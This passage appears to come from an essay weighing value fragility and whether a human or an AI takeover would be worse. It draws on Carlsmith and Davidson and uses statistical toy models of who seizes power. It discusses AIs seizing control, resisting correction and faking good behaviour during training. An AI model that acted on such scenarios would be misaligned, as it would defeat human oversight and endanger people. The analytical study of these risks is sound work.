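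The map does not show how connections change with learning, or how some chemicals alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain models still mostly omit such chemicals. This could matter a great deal for motives, because in people these chemicals affect mood, hunger and the response to reward. An emulation without them might know everything the original person knew but want different things.

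### What copying, speed and self-editing would change

Suppose someone produces a perfect emulation of a decent person. Its motives would be human-like at first, but it could do several things that might change them.

The emulation could also run faster than a human brain. At a thousand times human speed, waiting five seconds for a person to answer a question would feel like waiting 83 minutes. The emulation would probably lose interest in ordinary people and spend its time with other emulations. It would also live through a thousand years of experience in a single year, and its habits could change in that time. The diplomats' parking got worse over just a few years, even though they had friends and colleagues who lived at the same speed.

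If the emulation copied itself, the copies would be much less of a check on it than human helpers are on a tyrant. Suppose a ruler orders 100 officials to commit an atrocity, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the officials are identical copies in identical situations, they will all make the same choice, so the chance that none refuses is 95%.

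However, copies of the same person may have conflicting goals. If a woman wants to end malaria, a thousand copies of her all share that aim, but if she wants to be rich, each copy wants the money for itself, and they become rivals as soon as they exist. Copying would therefore be more useful to people devoted to a cause, including fanatics, than to selfish people.

An emulation that edited itself could become something its original would have hated. Suppose it decides it is slightly too soft-hearted and removes 5% of its compassion. The new version is a little harder and approves cutting 5% of what remains. After 100 such cuts, less than 1% of the original compassion is left, even though a version of the person agreed to each one. The emulation could prevent this by freezing its character, but then it could not learn from its mistakes. Self-editing would not necessarily make the emulation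 worse, but because of it, a close resemblance to a human at the start is weak evidence of what the emulation will want later.

### Value fragility between people

Even if the emulation never changed, its values would differ from other people's. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) asks whether that alone would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky and others fear that an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless future. Carlsmith points out that this argument doesn't mention anything specific to AI. Applied to people, it goes like this:

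1. If a powerful agent optimises the world extremely hard for values slightly different from yours, the result is nearly worthless to you.
2. Other people's values differ at least slightly from yours, and would still do so after careful reflection.
3. So if another person gained unlimited power and optimised the world in this way, the result would be nearly worthless to you.

The usual argument for the first step is that two sets of values can agree in ordinary life but recommend very different things in extreme conditions. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which train you take, but after that one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, most moral theories forbid stealing from the poor. But Alexander thinks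 that someone who took utilitarianism to its limit would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer who took their values to the limit might have everybody sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Carlsmith supports the second step with examples from people he knows. Yudkowsky thinks that a future in which everyone lived in pleasant illusions would be worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with it. Some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while others only want to eliminate suffering. These two kinds of utilitarian have much in common, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

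Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to drift as it reflects on them, because failed predictions can lead an agent to correct a false belief, but nothing in the world corrects its values in this way. Carlsmith replies that this is just as true of people, whose minds also contain competing drives. Someone who followed the argument to its conclusion would trust nobody else with unlimited power. They might not even trust themselves with it next week, because by then something as minor as reading a book could have changed their values slightly.

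Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks that many human rulers would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips, and he told the podcaster Patel that many people who became superintelligent would probably be nicer than certain kinds of AI. But anyone who uses value fragility as an argument against AI has to explain why it doesn't apply to people too.

### Where the argument can fail

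Carlsmith cites researcher Katja Grace's reply to the first step. A human face without a nose doesn't look like a face, so one could call faces fragile too. Yet image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Some small mistakes would be disastrous, but they may not be the kind that learning tends to produce.

A simple model also suggests that some differences in values do much less harm than others. Suppose Alice has 100 units of resources to divide between happiness (*H*) and freedom (*F*). She values the result at *H*^0.6 × *F*^0.4, and Bob values it at *H*^0.4 × *F*^0.6. Alice does best by spending 60 on happiness and 40 on freedom. Bob would have preferred the reverse, but Alice's choice still gives him 92% of the value he could have got by choosing for himself. If Alice instead doesn't care about freedom at all, she spends everything on happiness, and the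 result is worth nothing to Bob because one of his two factors is zero.

The second result depends on the assumption that Bob needs both goods. If the two goods simply added up, with the same weights, he would still get two thirds of his best possible value. But when people need several things at once, it matters more whether the ruler cares about all of them than whether the ruler ranks them correctly. This favours human rulers over alien ones, because people mostly want similar things. Unfortunately, people often want those things for themselves, so a selfish ruler may understand Bob's need for food and freedom perfectly and still give no weight to his welfare.

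Values might also converge if people thought about them for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. One commenter on his essay suggested that people's moral theories are mostly rationalisations of shared instincts. If so, a utilitarian who gained control of the universe would revise his theory before filling the universe with drugged rats. This seems plausible for such a bizarre case, but people's instincts also include favouring their own group. Another commenter doubted that he could reflect well without equals to argue with, and an unbounded agent would have no equals unless it created some.

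Selfish desires might also become satisfied. Suppose a ruler values the world at (own wealth)^0.99 × (everyone else's wealth)^0.01. This ruler is very selfish, but would still give away 1% of everything. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, that 1% would equal everything people now produce. So if resources became extremely abundant, a little concern for others might be enough to give everyone else a good life. But a ruler with no concern for others would give nothing, however rich he became. Carlsmith also notes that if desires can saturate in people, perhaps developers could make an AI's desires saturate too.

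Finally, power might stay divided. Carlsmith thinks much of the danger in these thought experiments comes from assuming that one agent controls everything. People have always had different values, and they have lived together partly because laws, rivals and elections prevent anyone from imposing their values on everyone else. But he adds that dividing power isn't enough unless at least some of those who hold it care about ordinary people. If they all want different kinds of office supplies, ordinary people could still lose everything.

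### Decency without a reputation to lose

Two commenters on the essay disagreed about how much the world already depends on people caring about each other. One pointed out that population growth adds billions of people with different values and reduces each person's share of power, but has probably made most people better off. He therefore doubted that adding AIs with different values would be bad in itself. The other replied that most people care about others' welfare for its own sake. He thought that about 1% of people are honest only when it benefits them, that even these few do a lot of damage, and that a world where 90% were like that would be horrifying.

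The first commenter answered with Adam Smith's remark that we don't owe our dinner to the baker's kindness. Even a completely selfish baker sells bread, and avoids fraud because customers would find out and go elsewhere. The commenter thought a world of such people would lose its charities but keep its laws and trade. But he admitted that selfish people have no reason to tell the truth when nobody will ever discover the lie.

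This admission matters more for an unbounded agent than for a baker. The agent's victims might well discover what it had done, but they could do nothing about it. If it doesn't need their labour or goods either, only its concern for them protects them. We would therefore need to know how much concern people have for strangers when they gain nothing from it. The two commenters disagreed about this, and neither had data.

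### Whether a human takeover would be worse

Carlsmith's argument implies that a human with unlimited power might be as dangerous as an AI. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking the human would be worse, though he presents this as a rough note and has limited confidence in it.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution favored ancestors who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness. But developers reward AI assistants for being honest and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. He concedes that this could change as automatically scored tasks make up more of an AI's training.

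But we need to compare the AIs that would seize power with the people who would, and both are probably worse than average. Davidson thinks this comparison makes AI look worse, because we are much less certain about its values than about people's, and they could be very good or very bad.

AIs can have better values than people on average even if the AIs that seize power have worse values than the people who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quality of an agent's values follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). People have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AIs are better on average, at 1, but vary more, with a standard deviation of 3. If every agent below −2 seizes power, then 2.3% of people and 15.9% of AIs do so. The average quality among those who seize power is about −2.4 for people and −3.6 for AIs.

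Davidson then says this picture is not quite right, because whether an agent seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on its willingness to cooperate, obey the law and accept correction. Suppose this cooperativeness has a correlation of only 0.3 with the quality of an agent's values, and that the least cooperative 2.3% of people and 15.9% of AIs seize power. The average quality of values among those who seize power becomes about −0.7 for people and −0.4 for AIs, so the AIs are again better.

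Both results come from one formula:

average among those who seize power = *μ* − *ρσ* · *φ*(*z*)/*Φ*(*z*)

*μ* is the average for the whole group, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *ρ* is the correlation between the quality of an agent's values and the trait that determines whether it seizes power. The cut-off *z*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is −2 for people and −1 for AIs. *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ*(*z*) is the share of the group below it. The ratio *φ*/*Φ* is about 2.37 for people and 1.53 for AIs. In the original version, value quality itself determines who seizes power, so *ρ* is 1 and the AIs' average is 1 − 3 × 1.53, or about −3.6. In the revised version, *ρ* is 0.3, so the AIs' average is 1 − 0.3 × 3 × 1.53, or about −0.4.

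In the original version, the AIs come out worse because their values vary more. If their values varied only as much as people's, the AIs below −2 would average about −2.3, slightly better than the people. In the revised version, the result depends on the correlation being weak, and the ranking changes at a correlation of about 0.45. Nobody has measured this correlation for people or AIs, and it may differ between them. Davidson expects people who seize power to be unusually narcissistic and ruthless, which implies a high correlation for people. He thinks developers might teach AIs good values but fail to teach them to accept correction, which implies a lower correlation for AIs. With correlations of 0.6 for people and 0.3 for AIs, the averages would be −1.4 for people and −0.4 for AIs.

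### Objections to Davidson's comparison

Davidson's readers raised several objections in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One was that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone, since hardly any competent person wants human extinction. Averages can hide this. Suppose that everyone dies if the agent in charge scores below −4. These are the results in the same example:

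| What determines who seizes power | Average, people | Average, AIs | Below −4, people | Below −4, AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of values | −2.4 | −3.6 | 0.14% | 30% |
| Cooperativeness (correlation 0.3) | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.03% | about 10% |

Even when the AIs that seize power are better on average than the humans who do, far more of them are catastrophically bad. In the example, AIs also seize power about seven times as often. But a bell curve may badly underestimate how many people are monstrous, and Davidson suspects there are more extremely bad people than his graph shows.

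Others doubted that today's pleasant assistants are evidence about an AI capable of taking over, because such an AI could fake good behaviour in training. Networks also sometimes learn the wrong goal, as when one that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Davidson expects AIs to care about things that people can at least understand. The ruler example doesn't refute this, since people understand rulers, but an AI could want something understandable that has no place for people.

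Several commenters thought everything depends on how hard it is to give an AI good values. Suppose easy and hard are equally likely, and an AI takes over in 5% of the easy cases and 90% of the hard ones. If a takeover happens, the chance that we were in a hard case is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. We should then expect the AI's values to be bad, even if AIs in the easy cases would be kinder than any person. This is a serious problem for Davidson's conclusion, though it depends on how bad the values are in the hard cases, which the example doesn't specify.

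Some readers saw advantages in a human dictator, who needs sleep, gets old and probably doesn't care what happens in distant galaxies. But a person who used AI to take over the world might also use it to live indefinitely, and might want those galaxies' resources to do so. Such a person would rely on AI for almost everything, so a human takeover might not be very clearly different from an AI takeover. Davidson adds that people are more prone to sadism and revenge, which an AI with alien motives would have no reason to share. He also allows that a dictator who already had everything might behave better.

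Readers disagreed about whether a dictator would want other people to exist. One argued that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and that a tyrant who could replace everybody with machines might do so. Another replied that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people. Someone who wants to be loved or feared needs people to love or fear him, and this reader doubted that machines would satisfy him. The first reader thought AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than people, and so might satisfy even a dictator. If the second reader is right, a human dictator would probably keep some people alive, perhaps in terrible conditions. Their descendants might eventually live better, which would be impossible if an AI had killed everyone.
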